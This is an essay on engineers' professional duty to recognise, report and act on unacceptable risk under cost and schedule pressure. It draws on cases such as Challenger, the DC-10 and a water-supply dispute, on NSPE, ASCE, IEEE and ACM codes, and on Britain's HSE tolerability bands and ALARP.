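# Engineers' responsibility to judge when risk has become unacceptable under cost and schedule pressure

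## What the duty is and why engineers have it

Engineers have a professional duty to recognize when a project's budget or deadline has made the risk to the public unacceptable, to say so, and to act if the people in charge go ahead anyway. Engineering societies put this idea first in their codes of ethics, in the "paramount clause", which places public safety, health and welfare before duties to an employer or client. Many serious incidents have little to do with technology, as Grubbe told chemical engineers in *Ethics* (2015), and their root causes are often money and time.

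Suppose a city has announced the opening day of a footbridge over a motorway. The deck hangs from steel rods, and the engineers planned to have a laboratory load and unload a sample rod two million times, about as many times as crowds will load each rod over the bridge's working life. The laboratory falls behind, so the project manager stops the test at 500,000 cycles to keep the opening date. The rod is still whole, and the test is recorded as "passed" in the report to the city. One engineer on the team knows from experience that when the type of weld used in the rod cracks, it usually does so at around a million cycles, which the shortened test never reached.

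### The basic terms

A hazard is a source of possible harm, here a heavy deck above moving traffic. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *The Engineer's Responsibility to Assess and Manage Risk* (Harris et al., 2019) explains that engineers often multiply the two, then add the products for all harms of the same kind: risk = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …, where p is the probability of a harm and h is its severity. They can't add a risk in deaths to a risk in dollars without first putting a price on a life.

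Suppose a sound rod in a bridge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any year, and a failure would kill ten people. The risk is 10 × 1/10,000, or 0.001 deaths a year, which averages one death every thousand years. The safety margin is the difference between the conditions engineers expect a system to meet and those at which it fails. If the densest crowd puts 100 kilonewtons on the rod, and the rod breaks at 200, the margin is 100 kilonewtons. If the weld then cracks, so that the rod breaks at 120, the margin shrinks to 20 kilonewtons. Nobody on the deck would notice, because the bridge still carries the same crowds. But if the yearly chance of failure has risen to 1 in 500, the risk is now 0.02 deaths a year, twenty times what it was.

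A risk is acceptable when the people entitled to decide have agreed to impose it, given its benefits and the cost of reducing it. Suppose the city council considered the price of thicker rods and set a limit of 0.002 deaths a year. The risk is within that limit if the rod is sound, but ten times the limit if it is cracked. Stopping the test early left no one with the evidence to tell whether the bridge meets the limit, and describing the result as "passed" hides that.

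### Why the duty is to judge a trade-off

The city has good reason to want its bridge on time, because people may be running across the motorway until it opens. Harris and colleagues point out that making a system safer generally makes it more expensive, and neither taxpayers nor customers can buy what they cannot afford. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992) observe in *Engineering Codes of Ethics* that if holding public safety paramount meant never putting anyone in danger, there could be no aeroplanes, mountain tunnels or chemical plants, and no rational engineer would endorse such a rule. Davis (2021), in *Engineering and ethics*, also counts the stewardship of resources among an engineer's obligations to client and employer, so an engineer who spends without limit to guard against remote dangers also fails in a duty.

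Saving time becomes a safety matter when it changes the safety margin and nobody has checked by how much. In the 1970s, maintenance crews at several airlines began removing the DC-10's engine together with the pylon that holds it to the wing. The approved procedure was to remove the two separately, but the new one saved about 200 working hours per aircraft. It also put too much force on the mounting points and cracked the structure. In 1979 an engine and pylon tore away from an American Airlines DC-10 during take-off from Chicago, and 273 people died. It was reasonable to want to save the time, but a mistake to treat an unapproved procedure as equivalent to the approved one. Harris and colleagues, who describe the case, warn engineers to be especially wary of shortcuts in running any system.

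One common test for weighing savings against danger calls a risk acceptable when the expected benefit at least equals the expected harm. Harris and colleagues defend it as systematic and fairly objective, but they also show that it ignores who is harmed and who benefits. Ford used a calculation of this type for the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could spill and burn when another car hit it from behind. The company compared the cost of a better tank with the cost of burns and deaths, at $200,000 a death, and the result favoured leaving the tank unchanged. Juries later awarded plaintiffs millions. Harris and colleagues doubt that the price put on a life was what angered the jurors. The calculation didn't show that a few motorists would be burned so that every buyer could save a few dollars.

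### Where the duty comes from

Writers on engineering ethics usually base the duty on three facts: engineers know things the public cannot know, the public relies on them, and the people exposed to the risk have not consented to it.

The most obvious reason engineers have this duty is that they know more than the people who rely on their work. Schultz-Bergin writes in *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* that a person without training in structural engineering cannot work out whether a bridge is safe to cross and has to trust the people who designed it and those who inspect it. In the footbridge case, even another structural engineer would be misled by reading only the word "passed". Position matters as much as expertise here, because only one person has seen both the weld and the shortened test.

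Engineers have so strong a duty partly because other people act on their work. Knowledge alone would not support it, since a retired welder walking past the site may know just as much about that weld, and few would say he does a professional wrong by keeping quiet. Society cannot check what professionals do, so it gives them a large role in setting their own standards and policing their members, and in return expects them to use their skill for the public good. Schultz-Bergin compares the engineer to a doctor, whose patients expect her to choose a treatment for their health and would feel betrayed to learn that she had chosen it for the hospital's income.

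An employer's willingness to run a risk does not settle whether it is acceptable, because the people exposed to it may not have consented. The drivers under the bridge had no say when the contractor and the city chose to open on the announced day. Luegenbiehl and Davis build this lack of consent into their definition of "the public", which covers people who are vulnerable to the powers an engineer wields for a client or employer because they lack information, technical knowledge or time to deliberate. A person can therefore belong to the public for one danger but not for another. The crew of the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986, knew about the ice on the boosters but not about the weakness of the seals, so they were members of the public with respect to the seals. Employees also belong to the public unless they knew the risk and could have refused it.

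Under this definition, an engineer can meet the duty by withholding approval, or by making sure that the people at risk know about the risk and can refuse it. Informing everyone is feasible with seven astronauts but not with several thousand drivers a day, so the engineer on the footbridge can meet the duty only by withholding approval.

### Engineering decisions and management decisions

The philosopher Michael Davis drew the best-known distinction between engineering and management decisions in "Thinking Like an Engineer" (1991), and the teaching text he wrote with Luegenbiehl explains the argument at length. He starts with the night before the Challenger launch, when a senior manager at the company that built the boosters asked its vice-president for engineering to think like a manager rather than an engineer. The vice-president did so and withdrew his objection to the launch.

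Luegenbiehl and Davis think the manager was asking the vice-president to change how he weighed what he knew. They find it implausible that he was to set his technical knowledge aside, on the view that managers handle people and engineers handle things, because the manager was an engineer too and had just gone through the evidence himself. A manager may balance safety against the client's wishes, the company's future and his own job, but an engineer has to give safety preference over them. On this account, a decision is an engineering decision whenever public safety is at stake, even if the person who makes it has "manager" in his title.

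Davis's argument for making safety the engineers' responsibility is unusual because it starts from engineers' own interests. Without a rule that puts safety first, he argues, an employer would sometimes want something profitable and dangerous. An engineer could object only as a private person, and the employer could treat her qualms as a handicap and replace her with a more willing colleague. If every engineer puts safety first, she objects as a member of the profession, and the employer gains nothing by replacing her. Each engineer therefore has reason to want the rule. None can claim an exemption to protect a job or a company's contract, because the rule exists to exclude those excuses.

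Luegenbiehl and Davis acknowledge that the argument holds only if engineers generally do behave this way. If they don't, the rule has no practical force and the engineer must fall back on private judgement. Their evidence that engineers follow the rule is that the booster company's engineers had unanimously advised against launching, which is one episode at one firm. Steven Goldberg, a law professor whose essay on the disaster is included in TU Delft's course materials, *The Challenger launch decision*, instead saw a profession in the 1980s with unclear standards, weak enforcement, and a fragmented collection of societies to oversee it. In another article, which *Ethical challenges in a technological environment* (1999) discusses, Davis traced the disaster to a breakdown of communication between engineers and managers, not to priorities alone.

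The word "preference" raises a further difficulty. In discussing a bribery case, Luegenbiehl and Davis let an engineer consider other interests only when choosing between options that protect the public equally well. Taken literally, that rule would oblige the city to buy ever thicker rods for the footbridge as long as each extra millimetre helped a little. Nobody builds like that, and Luegenbiehl and Davis's own remarks on tunnels and aeroplanes are inconsistent with that reading. The rule makes better sense with a limit: an engineer should not accept any saving of time or money as a reason to go ahead when the risk is unacceptable, but managers may settle cost and schedule when it is acceptable. How the rule applies then depends largely on where the limit lies and who has the standing to set it.

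### The objection that acceptability is a value judgement

The best argument against a strong engineering duty is that technical grounds alone can never settle whether it is safe to launch, which the Delft course materials describe as a normative question. An engineer can estimate that a reactor has a one in a thousand chance of an accident in forty years of operation, but a degree in nuclear engineering confers no special authority to decide whether a country should accept that chance. Goldberg uses the term "separatism" for the division of labour in which experts supply the technical inputs and managers and political bodies make the value decisions. He quotes the engineer and author Samuel Florman, for whom oil spills, pesticides and dams raise political questions that citizens should not hand over to engineers. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026), a paper from MIT, takes a similar position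 and calls such questions "trans-scientific", a term from the physicist Alvin Weinberg.

The objection is sound but limited. Separatism also protects the public from engineers who are too willing to accept danger, because it gives no special weight to any engineer's preferences, bold or cautious. The objection shows that engineers should not set the limit on acceptable risk alone, but it does not excuse them from saying when someone has exceeded that limit.

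Once a limit exists, comparing a risk with it is technical work. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams, has published such limits. As Harris and colleagues describe them, the case for spending more on safety weakens below 0.001 expected deaths a year, while above 0.01 there is strong justification for reducing the risk even if the dam will operate only briefly. Based on its historical record, the system that protected New Orleans from hurricanes before Katrina carried a risk of about 10 deaths a year, a thousand times the upper threshold. An engineer can report that figure without a theory of the value of life, but she needs to know that the limit applies. Harris and colleagues caution that the Bureau wrote its figures for dams, which are very different structures from hurricane defences.

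Novel designs often have no agreed limit, and sometimes, as with the footbridge, there is a limit but no longer any evidence to show whether the design meets it. Even then, only the engineer can report that the test stopped short of the range where this weld fails, so the city does not know whether the bridge meets the city's own limit. Goldberg thinks even a devout separatist would agree that the engineer should speak as an expert, outside the usual chain of command if need be, when she believes that others are suppressing or distorting her technical judgement and lives are at risk. Managers and councils need the facts to make the value decision that separatism reserves for them.

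### Recognising, speaking and acting

The duty has three parts, and an engineer can fail in any one of them while meeting the others.

Engineers must recognise an unacceptable risk before they can act on it, and recognising it takes more than honesty. In 1981 two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed during a party and killed more than a hundred people. Grubbe recounts that the structural engineer, who later lost his licence in several states, had not checked the steel vendor's drawings against his design. He had concealed nothing, but he had failed to look. Schultz-Bergin would call this a failure of the responsibility to think, which he separates from the responsibility to act. Under it, a professional answers for what she failed to consider as well as for what she did. Narrow attention is a common cause of such failures. In an essay that *Social Responsibility for Public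 Safety* cites, Davis urges professionals to step back from a "microscopic" view of their own role. On the footbridge team, the person who ran the shortened test may have done it perfectly without ever asking what it was for.

Speaking up means telling someone who can decide what to do about the danger, in terms that person can use. Engineers can understand a problem and still fail to do this. Hoke (2011), general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, found it striking that before the shuttles Challenger and Columbia were lost, engineers had recognised and understood the faults that led to the losses. A busy official will skim past "the test was shortened", even though it is true, whereas "the test could not have detected the failure we most expect" gives the city something to decide.

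When decision-makers have heard the warning and carried on, the engineer's remaining duty is to act. One of Grubbe's examples of how incidents happen is an engineer who tells the boss about a dangerous condition, is told that everything is fine, and never raises it again. That engineer has recognised the danger and spoken up, but the danger is still there. For the footbridge engineer, acting would mean refusing to sign the certificate that lets the bridge open. If the city opens it on somebody else's signature, acting would mean reporting the missing 1.5 million cycles to an authority with the power to close it.

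## What professional codes require when cost and schedule press on safety

The engineer who refuses to sign the footbridge's certificate can cite written rules in her support. Most codes of the main US engineering and computing societies put public safety first and also cover what to do when a superior overrules a safety judgement. They are much vaguer about how dangerous the bridge must be before the rules apply, how sure she has to be, and whom she should tell.

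### How public safety came to rank first

Older codes asked engineers to serve the client and to look after the public, without making clear which came first. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) once had one canon that required "due regard" for the safety of the public and of employees, and another that required engineers to act as faithful agents of their client or employer. The word "paramount" appeared only in a separate set of professional rules.

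In an early case, NSPE's ethics board ranked these duties. A manufacturer had a contract to build an automated mass-transit system, and the assembly failed its final tests. The engineer in charge reported the failure, but his superiors said the company would ship the equipment anyway, without telling the client, to meet its contract commitments. The board decided that his duty to be a faithful agent did not oblige him to accept a decision he knew to be dangerous, and that his duty of confidentiality did not oblige him to keep it secret. It said he should first exhaust every appeal inside the company and tell his employer what he intended to do, then inform the client and the responsible authorities.

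ASCE has had a *Code of Ethics* since 1914 but did not fully rank civil engineers' duties until 2020. The old code grouped its rules into canons, with no clear order of priority apart from the duty to hold public safety paramount (ASCE, 2020). It gave little help to an engineer torn between telling the truth and keeping a client's confidence. Members disagreed even about the priority of safety. Many assumed the safety canon outranked the others, but some thought other canons mattered more (ASCE, 2021). The new code lists duties to five groups in order of priority: society, the natural and built environment, the profession, clients and employers, and peers. Protecting the public outranks every other duty, including the other duties to society.

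IEEE, the international society for electrical and electronics engineers, also strengthened its wording. In 1990 its members agreed "to accept responsibility in making engineering decisions consistent with" public safety, and they now agree to hold public safety paramount.

### NSPE's rules on approving work and being overruled

Four rules in the current code of NSPE bear most directly on an engineer facing a tight budget or deadline:

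- **II.1.a:** If someone overrules engineers' judgement and this puts life or property in danger, they must tell the employer or client, as well as any other "appropriate" authority.
- **II.1.b:** Engineers may approve only engineering documents that conform to applicable standards.
- **III.1.b:** Engineers must tell clients or employers when they believe a project will not succeed.
- **III.2.b:** Engineers must not complete, sign or seal plans that fall short of engineering standards. If the client or employer insists, they must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

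The two rules on approval depend on having a standard to apply. If a published standard for bridge rods requires two million load cycles, the footbridge engineer cannot approve a report based on 500,000. If two million was only the team's own plan, neither rule clearly forbids this. The NSPE rule that came before III.2.b was broader, because it applied to plans "not of a design safe to the public health and welfare". It left more to the engineer's judgement, but it would have covered a design that met every standard and was still dangerous.

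Other NSPE rules require engineers to include all relevant information in their reports and forbid them to leave out a material fact. The length of the test is plainly material, so an engineer who wrote "passed" in the report to the city without stating that length would break the code, whether or not the rod was sound.

Rule II.1.a applies only after an engineer's judgement has been overruled. The footbridge manager shortened the test without asking anyone, so the engineer would have to object and be overruled before the rule applied to her. Until then, III.1.b applies, which has a lower threshold but only requires her to advise her client or employer.

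### The ASCE and IEEE codes

ASCE's *Code of Ethics* treats warning an employer and reporting to outsiders separately. Section 4d requires engineers whose judgement is overruled to promptly explain the consequences to clients and employers where the public may be in danger. Section 1i covers reporting to outside authorities, but it applies to "misconduct". A city official who hears about the shortened test, weighs it and lawfully decides to open the bridge may have made a bad decision without committing misconduct. On a literal reading, the footbridge engineer would then have no specific duty to report to outside authorities, only the general duty to protect the public. That general duty outranks her duty to keep the client's information confidential, so the code would still allow her to report.

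Section 4c may be more useful to her because it applies before anyone has disagreed. It requires engineers to tell clients and employers in good time about "any risks and limitations related to their work", and a test that stopped at a quarter of its planned length is a limitation.

The ASCE code binds members whatever their job, so it still applies to engineers who become managers. Hoke, the society's general counsel, applied the previous code to the managers who overruled the engineers before the Challenger launch. She accepts that managers will consider schedules and finances, but holds that these must not weaken the commitment to public safety.

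The current IEEE code has the simplest duty to warn. Members agree "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment", whether or not anyone has overruled them. The code doesn't specify whom they must tell. Members also promise to give honest and realistic estimates, which would cover completion dates as well as load calculations, and not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation.

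### The computing codes

The Association for Computing Machinery's code (ACM, 2018) addresses danger mainly in two principles. Under principle 1.2, "Avoid harm", computing professionals must report any signs of system risks that might result in harm. If leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. The code also warns that careless reporting is itself harmful, so professionals should assess the situation first. Principle 2.5 requests thorough evaluations of systems and their risks, with extraordinary care over machine learning. When nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess it frequently as it evolves in use, or not deploy it.

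The second principle matters more when a release date is close. It allows a team to release a system whose behavior it cannot predict if the team keeps checking it, but the ACM does not define "frequent" or specify what finding should make the team withdraw the system. A manager could promise frequent checks to keep the date, then cut them when the next deadline arrives.

Becker (2018), in *An analysis of Principle 1.2*, objects to another part of the code. When a system harms people by design, those responsible must make sure that the harm is ethically justified, but they need not justify it to anyone outside. Becker argues that this condones intentional harm too broadly. Releasing an undertested product is not usually intentional harm, but a similar difficulty arises when the people who want to meet a deadline also judge whether the remaining risk is justified.

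The software engineering code that the ACM shares with the IEEE Computer Society has the most to offer on cost and schedule. Its drafters, who included Michael Davis, finished it in 1998. An earlier draft had put the product first among its principles, and they moved the public to the top, as Communications of the ACM's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved* explains. Several clauses deal with the ordinary decisions that come before a crisis:

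- **Approval (1.03):** Engineers may approve software only with "a well-founded belief that it is safe, meets specifications, passes appropriate tests" and does no harm to quality of life, privacy or the environment.
- **Trade-offs (3.01):** Engineers should aim for high quality at an acceptable cost and on a reasonable schedule. The employer and client must understand and accept any significant trade-off, and users and the public must be able to consider it.
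- **Schedules (3.09 and 5.05):** Engineers and their managers must make realistic estimates of cost, time, staffing and quality, and assess how uncertain those estimates are.
- **Failing projects (2.06):** Engineers must collect evidence and report promptly if they think a project is likely to fail or to prove too expensive.
- **Managers (5.11 and 5.12):** Managers must not ask an engineer to do anything that breaks the code, or punish anyone for raising ethical concerns.

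Clause 3.01 would have changed the footbridge case early on. The project manager could still have proposed a shorter test, but he would have had to explain to the city what would be lost by shortening it, get the city's agreement, and let the people who would use the bridge consider the trade-off. Clause 3.09 applies to the original schedule. If the team had stated how uncertain the laboratory's finishing date was, the city might not have announced an opening day that depended on it. A weakness of the code is that these duties apply only "as appropriate", and the engineer or her boss has to decide when that is.

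### What the codes leave undefined

The rules that oblige engineers to give a warning differ in when they apply and whom they name.

| Code | What triggers the duty | Whom to tell | How sure the engineer must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE, II.1.a | Someone overrules the engineer, and life or property is in danger | Employer or client, and any other "appropriate" authority | Not stated |
| ASCE, 4d and 1i | Someone overrules the engineer and the public may be in danger (4d), or misconduct threatens the public (1i) | Clients and employers (4d), "appropriate authorities" (1i) | Danger need only be possible (4d), not stated (1i) |
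| IEEE | Something might endanger the public or the environment | Not stated | Danger need only be possible |
| ACM, 1.2 | Signs of system risks that might result in harm | Not stated, though whistleblowing may follow if leaders fail to act | "Any signs", after careful assessment |
| Software engineering code, 1.04 | Actual or potential danger from software | "Appropriate persons or authorities" | Reasonable belief |

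None of the codes attaches a number to "endanger". Even the sound footbridge rod carries a small risk of killing people, so a literal reader could find a duty to report in every structure. The threshold matters because engineers' duty changes when there is no danger. In a 1982 case, an engineer at a defence company had documented subcontractors' excessive costs and delays, and his employer rejected his reports. According to a later summary of the ruling, reproduced in EZ-pdh's training course *Ethics for Professional Engineers*, he had a right to take the matter further but no obligation, because the case involved no danger to public health or safety. Engineers therefore have to decide whether a deadline threatens lives or only wastes money, without a definition of "endanger".

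The NSPE Board of Ethical Review has given more guidance on "appropriate authority". In an opinion on a coal-industry design company, it recalls the case of a local government engineer who closed a bridge because its wooden piles had rotted. Residents faced a ten-mile detour, and about 200 of them signed a petition to reopen the bridge. A public works director who was not an engineer then had two props added and opened it to vehicles under five tons. Log trucks and tankers crossed regularly, while school buses went around. The board thought the engineer should press his supervisor to enforce the limit and, if that failed, go to county commissioners, state and federal highway officials, the state licensing board and others. In the board's view, giving in to public pressure when he believed the danger was great would mean abandoning his most fundamental obligation.

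That list suits public works, where someone has the legal power to close a bridge, but a software developer may have no official to call. Even where an authority exists, it may not care. The same opinion mentions a federal mine-safety agency that seemed uninterested in above-ground building rules unless there was an accident.

An engineer needs stronger grounds to approve a product than to report a danger. The software engineering code requires a well-founded belief that a product is safe before anyone approves it, so missing evidence is a reason to refuse. To report a danger, she needs only to reasonably believe that it may exist. By the same standards, the footbridge engineer can withhold her signature because nobody ran the other 1.5 million cycles, without having to prove that the weld will crack. An engineer who applies one standard to both decisions is likely to stay silent until she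 has proof, and the bridge will have opened by then.

### The water-supply case

The NSPE Board of Ethical Review's *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare* (2021) concerns a city water commission that bought its supply from distant reservoirs and was considering a switch to the local river to cut municipal spending and lower water rates. A consultant, Engineer B, reported that the river water would need treatment to stop old service pipes from leaching lead above the legal standard. Evaluating the water, then designing and building the treatment works, would take three years and require heavy investment. Engineer B and the commission's chief engineer, Engineer A, recommended a long delay at a sparsely attended public meeting. The commission voted to switch sources while the evaluation and design were still under way.

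The commission had kept the treatment works but changed the order of events, so that residents would drink the river water before the protection against lead was in place. Because the danger came entirely from this timing, a budget that included every safety measure could still look responsible.

The board reasoned that because the vote overruled both engineers, NSPE rule II.1.a required them to notify the commission and the appropriate authorities if they believed that life or property was in danger. Someone had apparently contacted the state regulator already, but the board wanted a formal presentation of the facts, findings and recommendations. Confidentiality did not excuse the engineers from reporting. In an earlier case, the board had found that an engineer acted unethically when he learned of electrical and mechanical violations while inspecting an apartment building and kept quiet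 because his report was confidential.

The board required the engineers to do the following:

1. Tell the commission formally about their concerns, including their belief that the project will not succeed.
2. Notify the commission and other appropriate authorities that an early switch puts public health at risk.
3. Report in writing to the state regulator, whether or not the commission consents. They may write a joint report, but each has a separate obligation.
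4. Pursue the matter further if the commission still refuses to change its plans.

The third step is hard for Engineer A because he works for the body he would be reporting. The board made no allowance for that, and he couldn't fulfill his duty by leaving the consultant to speak for both of them.

The board's reasoning is weaker on III.1.b, where it suggested defining success as a project in which "the public will not be endangered at all". No water system could meet that definition, so an engineer who used it would have to declare every project a failure. The engineers could have used a better measure, the drinking-water standard for lead, which the commission's plan was likely to breach.

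*Professional Responsibility if Appropriate Authority Fails to Act* (2023), a sequel from the NSPE Board of Ethical Review, considers how far the fourth step goes. Engineer B has warned the commission in person and in writing and has sent the report to the state. The commission drops him and his firm from the project and hires another consultant, who finds too little information to predict how severe any risk would be. Months later the state regulator approves the switch and allows five years to improve the treatment. The board concluded that Engineer B had met his obligations, provided his warnings were clear. It said that doing more would be his personal choice as a citizen, and that while he stayed with the firm he should act only with its agreement. The board added that it did not mean to restrain any engineer from whistleblowing, whose ethics it considered a separate subject.

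The two opinions are hard to reconcile. Under the 2021 opinion, the engineers had to keep going if their presentations failed, but the 2023 opinion placed no such obligation on Engineer B after they did fail. An older opinion in TU Delft's course materials, *NSPE Verdict*, is closer to the 2021 one. A city engineer had reported contamination of the water supply to the city administrator and some council members, and the board told her she should have gone "considerably farther". The most plausible way to reconcile the opinions is that an engineer must keep going until a body with power over the danger has clearly understood it. That would explain why the city engineer fell short and Engineer B did not. But in 2023 the board also relied on Engineer B's firm no longer representing the commission. It did not settle what Engineer A, still chief engineer, would owe the residents once the regulator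 had approved the plan.

The board also asked Engineer B to consider whether another engineer might reasonably judge the risk differently. It didn't ask a similar question of the second consultant, whose finding of "insufficient information" could equally have been a reason to wait.

### Whether codes change what people do

A code could be well written and still not influence anyone's decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined being a new lead developer at a company. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version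 and gave them a link to the full text.

Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Most came from real dilemmas, including questions developers had posted online about reporting problems, code quality and managing time. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests.

The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any scenario. The result held when the researchers excluded two students who appeared not to have read the code properly. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), his university's news service, that keeping the code up to date was admirable, but the team had found no effect on developers' decisions.

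The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the scenario about the responsibility to report, 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (71%) chose the first answer, compared with 33 of the 56 who did not (59%). A rough calculation suggests that, with groups of this size, the gap would have to be about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant, even before the correction the researchers rightly made for testing 11 scenarios. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general appeal to behave well.

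The experiment could not recreate the pressure that makes a code necessary, because nobody taking the questionnaire had a manager waiting for an answer or risked losing a job. It also could not test Davis's argument that a code makes it easier for an engineer to refuse, because her employer knows that any replacement would refuse too. That effect, if it exists, depends on the whole profession knowing the rule, so it would not show up in the private answers of someone who has just read it.

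Earlier research in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. Their own data hint that knowing about a real case might work better. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would build the cheating software, and students who did not mention it were more willing to do so. The researchers did not assign students to learn the story, so those who followed the news may simply have been more careful people. The finding is still a reason to teach engineers about past failures alongside the rules.

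### How codes are enforced

A code has the most force over engineers who hold a state licence, because a licensing board can revoke it. Several states revoked the licences of the structural engineer of the Kansas City hotel, who could then no longer lawfully offer his services in those states. A professional society can at most expel a member, who can keep doing the same job for the same employer.

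The societies have procedures for handling violations of their codes. ASCE has a committee that rules on alleged violations. The ACM asks members to consider reporting breaches, which may lead to "remedial action". IEEE revised its system for reporting, judging and punishing misconduct in April 2021, according to The Institute's *IEEE Revises Reporting Process for Professional Ethics Violations* (2021). But ASCE states in a footnote to its code that the code does not set a standard of care, the measure courts use to decide whether a professional was negligent. The NSPE board's opinions are guidance for engineers, students and the public, and the board warns that they are not legal advice.

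Most engineers in US industry are unlicensed, and the coal-industry opinion shows that having a licence can greatly affect an engineer's responsibilities. The company's managers, none of whom had an engineering degree, were changing a licensed engineer's structural designs without telling him. State law did not require him to sign or seal the drawings, but the NSPE Board of Ethical Review held him responsible for the design because the state listed him as the company's engineer-in-charge. He had to pursue his concerns inside the company and then, if necessary, take them to public officials. The managers had also made structural decisions, but NSPE's code did not apply to them because they were not engineers.

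The rules against retaliation have the same limit. IEEE's rule binds its members, and the software engineering code is addressed to people who manage software engineers, but neither binds the company. An executive who belongs to no professional society can therefore set an unsafe schedule and dismiss the engineer who objects without breaking any promise to a profession.

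## Setting the limit of acceptable risk before the deadline nears

At the start of a project, nobody knows which tests will go badly, so people can discuss how much risk is acceptable without knowing whose work the limit will delay. Near the end, everyone can see which limit would let the project finish on time. Someone who argues for a looser limit then may be sincere, but it is hard to tell whether they are arguing for it just to meet the deadline.

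Setting a limit early also leaves less to managers' discretion. On the night before the Challenger launch, the engineer Roger Boisjoly conceded that he had no data to quantify his worry about the seals. His company's managers concluded that it was "a judgment call and therefore a management decision", as Goldberg recounts in TU Delft's course materials. If the company had already agreed never to launch below the coldest temperature at which tests had shown the seals to work, the managers could have checked the expected temperature against that limit. They could still have waived the rule, but they would have had to admit that they were doing so.

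Meeting a limit usually costs less when engineers know it from the start. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives an example in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), its main account of how it makes decisions. Refusing planning permission for new houses near a chemical plant costs relatively little, but making an existing plant safe for the people already living beside it is expensive.

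Engineers know least about a design at the start, so a team that sets a risk limit early may set it too high or too low. The team also needs a rule for changing the limit. AI companies have the same difficulty with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards.

### The British tolerability bands

In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a planned nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. HSE later extended the resulting framework to all hazards. The framework has three bands, and HSE suggests boundaries between them for risks of death.

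| Band | Yearly risk of death for one person | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | The activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The activity may go ahead if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more, though cheap and easy improvements remain a duty |

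The upper limits are very loose. A worker who faced a 1 in 1,000 risk every year for 40 years would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. HSE concedes that the limits "rarely bite", because most British industries do far better. In 1999/2000 the annual risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing combined (excluding sea fishing). Being within the upper limit is therefore almost no evidence that a building site is safe enough.

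HSE has a separate limit for single accidents that kill many people. It considers the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this figure on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament had discussed the danger from them, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

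The bands combine three ways of judging risk, because HSE found each inadequate on its own. A fixed maximum protects every individual, but it can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits avoids that problem, but it sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person. The third approach requires the best available technology everywhere, so furniture makers would have to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory.

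HSE starts from good practice, meaning the precautions in official guidance and recognised standards. It expects companies to match these precautions regardless of their own risk estimates or how brief the exposure is. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard must be there even when someone will use the machine for only a few minutes. This matters near a deadline, when people are tempted to run a machine without a safeguard until a part arrives.

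### ALARP and gross disproportion

The ALARP test determines how much more a company must do about risks in the tolerable band. It comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held, in a passage that HSE quotes in its guidance to inspectors, that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". Whoever wants to leave out a precaution must prove that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

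HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says that spending £1m to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. There is no formula for cases between those extremes. HSE reports a rule of thumb from its nuclear inspectors, who start by treating a cost of up to three times the benefit as reasonable where workers are at risk. For the public, they use a factor of two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

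Economists would normally recommend a precaution only if it costs no more than it is worth, but the gross disproportion test can require a company to spend well beyond that point. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* tries to resolve this conflict. The test's legal basis is also open to question. *Legislation and proportionality*, from the health and safety magazine SHP, points out that *Edwards* was a personal injury claim, not a criminal case, and came before the 1974 Act that now governs workplace safety. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance, but defends the bias towards safety partly because it compensates for errors in the calculations.

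According to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a company cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, evidently poor engineering or a breach of a statutory duty. It also cannot use one to avoid relevant good practice, unless it has an alternative that is clearly at least as effective.

### A worked example

Suppose 50 workers at a chemical plant each have a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying in an explosion in any year. A £2m protection system would cut the chance to 1 in 50,000, and the plant will run for another 20 years.

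The company should first check which band the risk falls in. A risk of 1 in 5,000 is below the upper limit for workers but far above 1 in a million, so it is tolerable only if the company has made it as low as reasonably practicable. If the 50 people were residents outside the fence, the same risk would be twice the public limit, and the company would have to reduce it or stop, regardless of the rest of the calculation.

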